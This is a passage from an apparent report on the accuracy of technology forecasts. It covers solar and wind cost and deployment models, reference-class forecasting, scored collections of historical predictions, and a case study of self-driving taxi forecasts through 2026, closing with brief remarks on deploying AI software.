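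Way and colleagues knew of no evidence for cost floors and imposed none. Four years later, Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast one for wind power, even though Farmer was an author of both papers. They separated the cost of turbines from other investment costs, such as installation. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs have not declined. If both trends continue, the cost of wind power will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year, so no floor is visible yet. The wind floor is better justified than the modellers' floors because it rests on a measured trend and applies only where the data support it.

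It also means that a forecaster can get different answers from the same history depending on whether they treat a technology as one thing or several. *The structure of technological learning* found this for electrolysers, where equally defensible ways of dividing up the learning gave materially different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate. The error formula doesn't include this uncertainty.

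### Experts compared with models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. It compared probability forecasts that experts had made in earlier years with forecasts generated from the same period using Moore's and Wright's laws. The models' ranges contained the actual cost more often, and their medians were closer to it. Both sets of forecasts underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

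For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Given the experts' record, those ranges are probably too narrow. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Making all expert estimates more optimistic therefore wouldn't fix them.

CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that models need a history of costs, and that experts are often the only source of information for an emerging technology. The comparison could include only technologies with enough data for both methods, so it provides little evidence about technologies with no cost history to extrapolate.

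Experts may be more reliable if they rate a technology's characteristics rather than predict its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a form of reference-class forecasting in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customizing. The forecaster then uses learning rates from past technologies with similar ratings. When researchers tested this method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to collect heat), the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

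### Leading countries as a reference class

Deployment forecasts can use a reference class too, because countries adopt solar and wind at different times. In 2021 Aleh Cherp, Jessica Jewell and colleagues compared climate scenarios with the fastest growth individual countries had achieved. Among larger countries, only Germany had sustained onshore wind growth at the rate typical scenarios required worldwide, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change*.

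They used maximum growth because it is easier to estimate than the ceiling. At its steepest, a logistic curve with growth rate r and ceiling L rises by r·L/4 a year. If a country's solar share peaks at a growth of one percentage point a year, r could be 0.4 with a ceiling of 10%, or 0.2 with a ceiling of 20%. A forecaster can't tell from the peak which pair is right, but she needs only the product of r and L to know how fast the share grew at its steepest. When Jakhmola and colleagues refitted their curves to shorter and shorter histories, the estimated ceilings changed a great deal and the maximum growth rates much less.

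Jakhmola and colleagues turned this into a forecasting model called PROLONG. They simulated 13,000 worlds, each with 150 countries that adopt a technology at different times. They trained a machine-learning program on these worlds to relate growth in the early countries to global growth, then applied it to data from real early adopters. The model also allows for a second burst of growth, because a slowdown in one country often ends when policy changes. In Greece, the Netherlands, Australia and China, wind or solar grew faster after the first peak than before it.

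They tested the model by using data up to 2015 to forecast shares of world electricity in 2023.

| Method | Solar | Onshore wind |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 12% | 13% |
| Logistic curve | 1.5% | 5% |
| PROLONG (median) | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Actual | 5.3% | 7% |

PROLONG did clearly better than either curve, and it also beat simple curves on gas turbines, nuclear power and mobile phones. But Jakhmola and colleagues already knew the outcomes when they designed it, and for wind and solar they kept whichever version did best in such tests. A simpler forecast, the geometric mean of the two curves (the square root of their product), would have done nearly as well in this case, giving 4.2% for solar and 8.1% for wind.

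Its forecasts of the future may be too low for solar. The median for 2030 is 12.3% of world electricity, with a 50% range from 10.6% to 14.8%. Reaching the median would require a gain of one percentage point a year from 2023. At the average output Baumgärtner and Farmer report, 600 GW of new panels would generate about 720 terawatt-hours a year, or just over 2% of world electricity. Unless installations fall sharply, or grids can't use much of the power, solar will probably exceed the median.

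This is probably because the early-adopting countries bought panels when they were much more expensive. A country starting now may grow faster than any of them did, so the reference class can go out of date while the forecaster is using it. Jakhmola and colleagues accept that forecasts based on projects already under way are usually more accurate for the next five years. Unusually, the IEA's main solar scenario was higher than most of PROLONG's range when they compared the two.

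### Did cost forecasts succeed where deployment forecasts failed?

Trend forecasts of cost succeeded where most forecasts of deployment failed. Deployment changed more than cost, but that only partly explains the difference. Measured on a log scale, Farmer and Lafond's median forecast captured about four-fifths of the fall in panel costs between 2013 and 2023. The logistic ceiling captured only about a fifth of the growth in capacity between 2015 and 2025, and a forecast of continued exponential growth in total capacity overshot by about 40%.

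Cost was easier to forecast partly because the forecaster didn't have to estimate a ceiling or guess when growth would slow. But the 2,905 model projections were also cost forecasts, and they failed badly because modellers overrode the trend with limits they couldn't justify. Experts made the same kind of mistake to a lesser degree.

Cost forecasts based on Wright's law also depend on a forecast of deployment. If each doubling of capacity cuts the cost of panels by 20%, someone who believed in 2015 that solar would stop growing at 397 GW would have expected the cost to fall by another 16%. Growth to 2.7 TW implies a fall of 55%. Moore's law avoids this problem because it predicts cost from time alone, and this has worked well while deployment kept growing.

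That growth has to slow, because Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. Moore's law predicts that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law predicts $12 to $15 with plausible deployment. Past data can't settle which is right, because production has grown roughly exponentially for as long as costs have been falling, and under exponential growth the two laws predict nearly the same cost trend.

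## Scored collections of old technology forecasts and the use of reference classes

The solar forecasts allow a fair comparison of methods, but they cover only one very successful technology. Researchers have collected and checked hundreds of old forecasts to find out how often technology forecasts in general come true. Such a collection can also serve as a reference class for judging new forecasts.

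### Inside and outside views

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished two ways to forecast a project. A planner who takes the inside view works through the project's steps and the obstacles she can foresee. One who takes the outside view looks at how similar projects turned out. Kahneman's example was a textbook he was writing with colleagues in Israel. They privately guessed that it would take another 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced member of the team about comparable groups, and learned that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years. The experienced colleague had known how those groups fared when he made his own guess, which was as optimistic as the others.

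Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. After choosing a class and placing the new case among its outcomes, the forecaster adjusts for what is unusual about it. Kahneman and Tversky's method of adjustment amounts to a simple formula:

forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates of this kind and the actual outcomes. As r rises from 0 (worthless estimates) to 1 (perfect ones), the forecast moves from the class average to the forecaster's own estimate. For the textbook, a class average of 8.5 years, an estimate of two years and an r of 0.2 give a forecast of 7.2 years. The forecaster would have to state separately the 40% chance of never finishing.

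Flyvbjerg's evidence for the outside view comes mainly from transport. He and his colleagues compared the final costs of 258 projects with the estimates made when the decision to build was taken.

| Type of project | Number | Average cost overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |

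Flyvbjerg converted these distributions into recommended budget increases for British transport planners. About half of the rail projects had overrun by 40% or more, and one in five by 57% or more. A planner who estimates £1 billion for a new line would therefore need to budget £1.4 billion for an even chance of staying within budget, and £1.57 billion for an 80% chance.

The overruns are strong evidence that planners underestimate costs, but they don't show how accurate the corrected forecasts are. Measuring that requires testing the correction on projects outside the reference class. The correction may also stop working if planners expect it and lower their first estimates to compensate.

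### Base rates for a technology in the trough

Technology forecasters rarely have data this good. For a technology that has fallen out of fashion, the best available base rate may be The Economist's rough estimate that four in ten recover from the trough. The estimate has no time limit, so a forecaster would have to collect the dates herself. Suppose she finds that 20 of 50 past technologies recovered from the trough, eight of them within five years, eight more within ten years and four later.

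| Years in the trough | Technologies still there | Of these, number that later recovered | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 5 | 42 | 12 | 29% |
| 10 | 34 | 4 | 12% |

If the technology she is studying has already spent five years in the trough, the right starting point is 29% rather than 40%. She can then adjust for evidence about the particular case. Suppose that, after five years, customers were placing repeat orders for 60% of the technologies that later recovered but only 20% of those that didn't. Because repeat orders were three times as common among the technologies that recovered, seeing them triples the odds of recovery from 0.4 (12 to 30) to 1.2, which is a probability of 55%.

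This adjustment is much larger than most hunches would justify, and it depends on a count of repeat orders across the whole class. If she had guessed the 60% and the 20% from her impression of the product, she would have returned to the inside view.

### How often old forecasts came true

The oldest forecasts in these collections date from 1890. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

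In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel to judge them. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight judges rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable success, to 5, for an absurd idea, with 3 meaning "not yet". A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower. This is fairly strict, because a forecast with seven ratings of 2 and one of 3 would fail.

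Judges rated about 45 of the hundred forecasts as correct. They gave their highest ratings to forecasts such as widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and their lowest to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field.

Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates that these innovations would arrive by 2000. Their wording is somewhat ambiguous, but Muehlhauser points to their list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds equivalent to probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they presumably thought the main hundred were more likely.

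Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether accuracy depended on the forecasting method, the time horizon or seven other attributes. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, according to Kott and Perconti (2018) in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. For example, if a forecast made in 1990 predicted an event in 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

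Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, wrote a larger study for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess and verified 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than random guesses. An earlier round had verified 310 forecasts, which are apparently the ones in the 2013 article.

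Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts of what ground warfare would be like in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a military adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 to 1. A forecast scored 1 if a prototype had passed its tests, a company was selling the system, or any army was using it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

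*The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a study in which the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky commissioned the study and wanted it to cover people who had thought about the future but weren't famous for being right about it. Arb searched about a third of the writers' non-fiction and rated each prediction for accuracy and difficulty. Of the predictions made at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's successes but noted that some of Heinlein's were obvious, such as the prediction that there would be no time travel.

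| Collection | Sample | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 forecasts from 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Apparently 310 forecasts | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 1,055 verified forecasts | Event near the predicted date | Six of eight methods beat chance |
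| Kott and Perconti | 81 forecasts from the 1990s, mostly for 2020 | System ready, on sale or in use anywhere | 76% (average score) |
| Arb Research | Three writers' predictions, 30 or more years ahead | Correct in the scorers' judgement | 35% to about 50% |

### Accuracy by method and horizon

Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, only forecasting method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as trend extrapolation, were the most accurate overall. Experts forecast the most events that eventually happened, but were less good at predicting when. A forecaster could therefore ask experts which technologies will work and use trends to estimate the dates.

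The predicted events were as likely to come early as late, but Flyvbjerg's reference-class correction works on errors that mostly go in one direction. Adding 40% to every predicted waiting time would improve some technology forecasts and make about as many others worse.

Quantitative methods may have done better partly because they were used on easier questions. A forecaster can extrapolate a trend only where someone has measured one, and technologies with long, steady records are probably easier to predict by any method. Albright suggested this as a reason why computing forecasts did well, since computing costs were already falling steadily in 1967. Nobody assigned methods to questions at random, so the collections can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the question. Mullins's team also found that the attributes they had recorded were not enough to predict which forecasts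 would be accurate.

*Forecasting technological innovation* (2012) tested several trend methods on past data and found that forecasts based on production were more accurate than those based on time. A forecaster who uses production has to predict it first, as with Wright's law for solar panels.

The collections agree less about the value of expertise. Wise found that experts predicted hardly better than anyone else. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, scored well-known futurists at between 3% and 10% and blamed their shallow knowledge of their subjects. Steve Yegge, a software engineer writing about his own industry, got 4.5 out of 9. But most of Yegge's predictions were for only five to ten years ahead, and Luu picked him and the other good forecasters from memory, after noticing that they were often right. Wise's sample is less open to that kind of selection.

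Machine learning can combine extrapolation with a reference class. Glavackij and colleagues fitted S-curves and ARIMA models to monthly counts of research papers. They also used a recurrent neural network, a program that processes a series step by step and keeps a running summary of it. They cut the series into about 13,000 overlapping six-year windows and trained the network to predict the last three years of each window from the first three. It could therefore learn from many fields what tends to follow a given pattern, while each S-curve was fitted to the history of only one field.

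The table shows percentage errors for fields that Glavackij and colleagues kept out of the training data.

| Method | Young fields: mean | Young fields: median | Mature fields: mean | Mature fields: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 5,876% | 43% | 35% | 23% |
| ARIMA | 60% | 52% | 50% | 27% |
| Neural network | 43% | 32% | 39% | 25% |

The network was clearly best for young fields, where a forecaster most needs help, and S-curves were slightly better for mature ones. But the comparison covers at most about fifteen fields, and it favours the network because Glavackij and colleagues trained it on the full histories of the other fields, including the years to be forecast. If paper counts rose in many fields at once, the training data already included that rise. A fairer test would end the training data at the date of the forecast.

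The effect of horizon is harder to judge, because the 76% accuracy Kott and Perconti found for forecasts more than 20 years ahead seems to contradict the 14% Fye and colleagues found beyond ten years. Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring rules. If a 1995 forecast said a system would exist in 2020, and it was ready in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count a success because the system existed by the deadline. Under Fye and colleagues' 30% rule, the forecast would fail because the system did not appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027.

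Fye and colleagues scored all forecasts by the same rule, and forecasts with longer horizons did much worse, even though the rule allows an error of six years on a 20-year forecast and only three years on a 10-year one. The study excluded forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so its results don't cover the range that Kott and Perconti examined.

### Vague forecasts and lenient scoring

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's record shows how much a success rate can depend on the scorer. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis counted 127 of 147 predictions (86%) as right or "essentially correct". Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited and put the figure at 7%. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that outside assessors judged about 30% of his predictions true and slightly more than 10% impossible to decide.

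Scorers disagree partly because forecasts are vague. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If the internet counts as the data store, the forecast could be right or wrong depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Scoring forecasts only as right or wrong can also undervalue precise ones. Another of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level was about 370. Strictly, the forecast was wrong, but it was far more useful than many vague forecasts that were scored as right.

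If researchers leave out vague forecasts, their sample is no longer typical. Mullins's team verified fewer than half of the forecasts they had extracted. Kott and Perconti excluded whole books for being too general. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became a plain prediction, which probably made some forecasts look worse than they were. They were more lenient in other ways, accepting a system from any country and not requiring any army to have adopted it on a large scale.

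Their list contained contradictory forecasts. One author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on aircraft or ground vehicles. At least one of two such forecasts must be wrong, but the other will often be right, so a long list of opposing forecasts will score well above zero without any skill. Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they didn't count the important technologies that all their authors missed. A military planner may care more about those than about a system that was forecast but never arrived.

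Muehlhauser concluded that it is hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts. Forecasters seldom stated probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, and they had little reason to be careful because they didn't expect anyone to check. Above all, there is usually no naive forecast to compare theirs with. A 50% success rate would be excellent for a list of unlikely inventions and poor for a list of obvious ones. The random guesses that Fye and Mullins used as benchmarks did not convince him.

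One small collection that Kott and Perconti describe can be compared with chance. In 1981, researchers predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen by 2011 and that nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18. Random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result is some evidence of skill. The evidence is weak, though, because an informed person could probably have done better than chance without much effort.

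These objections weaken the overall success rates more than the comparisons within a collection. The same judges scored Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts and their forecasts in other fields on the same scale, so lenient scoring alone can't easily explain the difference. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap with different forecasts, judges and rules.

### Choosing between reference classes

Any case belongs to many classes, and their base rates may differ. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and the logician John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century. In Flyvbjerg's data, for example, an underground railway is both a rail project, with an average cost overrun of 45%, and a tunnel, with an average of 34%. Outcomes within each class vary much more than the two averages differ, so the choice of class matters less here than it seems to.

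The estimated accuracy of a technology forecast can vary widely with the reference class chosen. Suppose an army predicts that it will have driverless supply trucks in 20 years. In Kott and Perconti's collection, forecasts about vehicles and other platforms scored 66%, while those about command and control, which includes decision-making software, scored 81%. Albright's results for fields other than computing suggest 50% or less, and Fye and colleagues' results for long horizons suggest 14%.

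The army could resolve some of this disagreement by stating exactly what it is predicting. If it is predicting that the trucks will exist by a given date, the 14% is the wrong base rate, because it measures how often an event happened close to the predicted date. But a more exact prediction wouldn't settle whether a driverless truck is more like a vehicle or more like software.

A forecaster might try to solve the problem by choosing the narrowest class that fits, but narrow classes contain few cases. If 40 of 100 past technologies succeeded, the 95% interval for the underlying success rate is roughly 30% to 50%. If two of five succeeded, it is about 5% to 85%. She can instead combine a narrow class with a broad one:

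estimate = (k + w·b)/(n + w)

The estimate is (k + wb)/(n + w), where k of the n cases in the narrow class succeeded, b is the base rate in the broad class, and w is the weight given to the broad class, measured in narrow cases. If four of five close analogues succeeded, the broad base rate is 40% and w is 10, the estimate is 8/15, or 53%. With w = 2 it would be 69%, and with w = 50 it would be 44%. The forecaster can estimate w from past data. If success rates vary widely between narrow classes, the broad class is a poor guide and w should be small. Without such data, the forecaster has to choose w by judgement and should show how much the estimate depends on it.

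Another solution is to average the results from several classes. If three defensible classes give 20%, 40% and 70%, the average is 43%. The squared error of this average is never larger than the mean squared error of the three forecasts. The best of the three may do better, but the forecaster doesn't know in advance which one that is. To forecast a cost or a date, she can also pool the outcomes from all three classes and report a wide interval.

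Averaging across reference classes doesn't help if they all share the same fault. A forecaster could group the early adopters of solar power by income, climate or policy, but every group would still have adopted it when panels were expensive.

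## Self-driving cars

For more than a decade, forecasters have used nearly every method described so far to predict when self-driving cars would arrive. They disagreed about which past technologies to use for comparison. Some expected driverless cars to spread as quickly as smartphones, while others expected decades of slow growth, as with automatic gearboxes.

The forecasts cover different products. Engineers grade automation from level 0 to level 5. A level 4 car drives itself in a limited area or in suitable conditions, and a level 5 car does so in all normal conditions. The roboticist Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that "self-driving car" once meant a car that a family could own, and now usually means a driverless taxi.

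### The record up to late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It operated in five cities at the end of 2025. In September 2026, it operated in 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five cities within a single week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

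Waymo says little about how many cars it has in each city, so the table relies on outside estimates. Brooks cites the estimates for 2025, and *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates for 2026.

| Area | Cars, August 2025 | Cars, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 800 | Over 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | 500 | Over 900 |
| Phoenix | 400 | Over 500 |
| Austin | 100 | Over 300 |
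| Atlanta | 36 | Over 200 |
| Other areas | 0 | Over 500 |
| Total | About 1,800 | Over 3,600 |

Waymo's fleet roughly doubled in a year but is still tiny. The United States has about 260 million cars, and about 14 in every million are Waymo's. Private buyers can't yet buy a level 5 car, but Litman (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, thinks they may go on sale in some places by the late 2020s.

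The best data on rides come from California's regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Weekly rides peaked at about 330,000 in April, fell to an average of about 288,000 in July and August, and then jumped to 357,000 in September.

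An S-curve fitted in August would probably have put the ceiling too low, because ridership seemed to have levelled off. The slump may have had little to do with demand, since it coincided with a safety-critical change in supply. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months and restored access only gradually from the end of July.

### Gartner's placements

Autonomous vehicles were at or near the peak of Gartner's 2014 chart, according to Pew Research Center (2014). Gartner (2015) put them at the peak and noted that all the major carmakers had near-term plans for them. The table shows Gartner's estimates of the time to the plateau and the dates they imply. The estimates up to 2018 come from Business Insider's *Wide adoption of self-driving cars could be only 5 years away*, City A.M.'s *Driverless cars, artificial intelligence and blockchain* (2016), The Next Web (2017) and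 City A.M.'s *Flying cars, AI and blockchain* (2018). The last is from Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024).

| Year | Position | Years to plateau | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Peak | 5–10 | 2020–2025 |
| 2016 | Past the peak | More than 10 | After 2026 |
| 2017 | Peak | More than 10 | After 2027 |
| 2018 | Past the peak | More than 10 | After 2028 |
| 2024 | Slope | 5–10 | 2029–2034 |

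Self-driving cars may appear to move back along the curve in 2017 only because two reporters read a dot near the top differently. The entry also changed. BigDATAwire's *Gartner Sees AI Democratized in Latest Hype Cycle* (2018) lists it as autonomous driving at levels 4 and 5.

Gartner's 2015 estimate was wrong, as its revision a year later had suggested. The 2016 estimate was correct, because ten years have now passed without mainstream adoption, and the 2017 and 2018 estimates will probably prove correct too. But "more than ten years" sets no latest date, so it would be right even if driverless cars never became common. Gartner has also lowered the threshold for the plateau, from 30% of the target audience in 2003 to about 20%.

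Gartner did better at identifying the phases. Gartner (2023) placed autonomous vehicles in the trough. Late that year General Motors suspended its robotaxi company, Cruise, after one of the cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and it closed the company in December 2024. Gartner had already moved autonomous vehicles to the slope by June 2024, which looks right given Waymo's growth since then. Autonomous vehicles are one of the few technologies to have gone through a recognisable peak, slump and recovery.

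The placement on the slope is harder to justify by adoption. In Gartner's 2003 scheme, a technology on the slope has reached about 5% of its audience, which is true of driverless cars only if the audience is something like taxi passengers in San Francisco. Gartner also misjudged how the recovery would happen. In 2024 it expected automation to spread gradually through ordinary passenger cars, without a "robotaxi-based revolution", and noted that driverless services had been slow to reach new cities. Waymo then added more than ten cities in about two years.

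### What companies promised

Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by 2025, and none came true on time. He says none has come true since, but he doesn't count a service as driverless if remote staff sometimes help the cars. By a looser standard, some of the predictions might count as having come true late. The list isn't a random sample, and executives had commercial reasons to sound confident.

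Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, predicted in 2015 that his son would never need a driving licence, because driverless cars would be everywhere by 2019, when the boy would be old enough to drive. According to Litman, Urmson forecast in 2019 that hundreds or perhaps thousands of self-driving vehicles would be on the road within five years. That was about right, since Waymo alone had 1,500 by May 2025. When he made the second forecast, Urmson had four more years of experience and was predicting a much smaller change.

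Companies' plans for the following year have been more reliable when the company already ran a driverless service. Waymo promised two new cities for 2025 and opened both. It promised five for 2026 and had opened nine by September. Tesla's chief executive said in October 2025 that its Austin service would grow to 500 cars that year, but he cut the target to about 60 the next month. He also wanted to enter six more cities by the end of 2025, but Brooks found that Tesla was operating in none of them. At that point Tesla still put a safety monitor in cars carrying paying customers. A company's record of keeping its own promises is a small reference class, but here it would have correctly identified Waymo's forecasts as more reliable than Tesla's.

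### Forecasts based on earlier technologies

Litman, a transport planner, bases his forecasts on how earlier vehicle technologies spread. Automatic gearboxes took about 50 years to reach 90% of new American cars. Airbags took 25 years to become universal, and only because the government required them. Hybrids had only about 4% of the market after more than 25 years.

In *Ready or waiting* (2014), Litman assumed that fully driverless cars would go on sale around 2020. He projected that in the 2040s they would account for about 50% of new sales, 30% of all cars and 40% of travel. By 2026 he had delayed the assumed start of sales by most of a decade, but he still gave 2045 as the earliest date for half of new sales. His more cautious detailed projections put the share at 20% to 40% in the 2040s.

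Earlier vehicle technologies are a sensible reference class for self-driving cars that households buy, because a family usually waits until it needs another car and then decides whether the new feature is worth the extra money. Those technologies are a worse guide to self-driving taxis, because an operator saves a driver's wages and can add cars whenever it has the money and permission. Litman recognises that taxis and trucks will probably automate first, but his projections for sales and the total fleet don't show how quickly a taxi service could spread through cities.

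In *Market Penetration Model for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lavasani, Jin and Du (2016) also forecast adoption from the experience of earlier technologies, using a diffusion model. Litman considers their results roughly consistent with his own. Such models have a weakness here, because the Bass model measures time from launch and can't predict when the launch will be. On the curve used earlier, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, 44% of eventual buyers have bought after six years. That would be 2026 if sales had begun in 2020, and 2036 if they begin in 2030. A ten-year error in the launch date therefore shifts the whole forecast by ten years, even if p and q are exactly right.

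*A General Framework to Forecast the Adoption of Novel Products* (2022) describes a simulation of how people influence one another's purchases, based on a survey of 1,495 Nashville residents. In one scenario, driverless cars reach about 80% of the market in 31 years. This assumes that 90% of buyers are satisfied and that the price starts at $60,000 and falls by 5% a year, to about $12,000 at the end of the period. If the price fell by only 2% a year, it would end at about $32,000. Waymo now has more than 100 driverless cars in Nashville that residents can hail instead of buying their own.

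### Which forecasts look best so far

On private ownership, the slow forecasts have been more accurate so far. But a naive forecast that nobody would own a driverless car by 2026 would have done just as well, so Litman's curve has hardly been tested. The fast forecasts look much worse. Litman cites several from 2017 in which most vehicles would drive themselves by 2030. If Waymo doubled its fleet every year until then, it would have about 58,000 cars, or 0.02% of the American total.

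The pessimists have done worse on taxis. Jack Opiola, a consultant whose views appeared alongside Litman's 2014 article, said that no car would master city driving without human help "in our lifetimes". In 2018, Brooks predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point. He concedes that Waymo offered something that looked like this in San Francisco eight years early, though with remote helpers and less freedom over where to stop. His forecast that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028 looks much more likely to hold, since Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027 to prove him wrong.

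The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous vehicles timeline and roadmap ahead* combines the two views. It forecasts that cars with driver assistance will dominate new private models through 2035 and that large robotaxi services will stay limited to selected cities for the next decade. This is consistent with events so far, but the forecast is vague because "selected cities" could mean 20 or 200.

### From a demonstration to a service

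A company can demonstrate a driverless car with one good trip, but a service has to handle the problems that come up over millions of trips. Litman reports that test vehicles may be able to reach 80% to 90% of the places people want to go, and that each further improvement is harder. At 90%, someone who traveled to and from work five days a week would have about one failed trip a week.

Growth also exposes problems that didn't matter in a small fleet. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the junctions as four-way stops, but some sent confirmation requests to remote staff first. This had worked in smaller power cuts. Now far more cars relied on the same staff, a shared dependence that human drivers rarely have, so requests piled up, stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

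Evidence on fatal crashes takes a long time to collect because they are rare. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. An equally dangerous driverless fleet would have about a 5% chance, or exp(−3), of covering 300 million miles without one. A company would therefore need to drive roughly that distance without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars were safer. Waymo's cars in California each cover up to about 60,000 miles a year, so a test fleet of 100 would need 50 years. At the 33.3 million miles that the whole California fleet drove in the third quarter of 2026, the same distance would take a little over two years. A company can therefore get strong evidence about fatal crashes only after putting a large fleet on the road, and a major software update may make the older miles less relevant.

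Minor collisions provide evidence sooner. Hubbard reports that Waymo had 201 in California that quarter, down from 291, even though its cars drove 18% further. That is a clear improvement, but the regulator counts even the slightest contact, so the figure doesn't show how often the cars would kill someone.

Regulators then have to accept the evidence, and they may do so one place at a time. In August 2026 California approved a Waymo expansion that covers 18 counties, up from five in the company's previous filing. Waymo said it would open the new areas gradually, so a forecaster can't tell from the approval when service will start in each area. According to Gartner, developers will also be legally liable for how their cars drive, which gives them their own reason to wait.

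Cost slows expansion further, because driverless cars still need human labour. In California, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars almost 162,000 times in the quarter, or about once every 200 miles. Brooks had repeated a belief that cars needed help every few miles, though the official count may leave out questions that staff answer before a car stops. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Its cars drove nearly 48% of their miles that quarter without a passenger, and those miles earn no fare but still require remote help.

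The slow replacement of old vehicles also delays the spread of driverless private cars. Litman notes that cars more than ten years old make up about half the fleet but do only a fifth of the driving. Even if every new car from tomorrow were driverless, it would take about ten years for half of all cars to be driverless, though by then they would do about 80% of the driving. Taxi companies largely avoid this delay because their passengers don't have to replace a car.

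### Which constraints also apply to software

AI delivered as software almost entirely avoids the last of these delays. A company can send a new model to phones and computers people already own, and seldom needs a permit for each city. Smartphones and personal computers are therefore a better reference class than gearboxes for most such products, even though they were a misleading one for cars.

Rare failures still matter when a mistake is expensive or hard to undo. A person can correct a badly drafted email before sending it, but a program that controls a power station or prescribes drugs may need to be about as reliable as a self-driving car. Until it is, someone has to check its work, as a safety driver does. Checking reduces the savings from automation, so a forecaster who has seen a successful demonstration also needs to know how often people will have to step in. Shared failures could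 be worse than in San Francisco, because millions of customers may depend on the same model.

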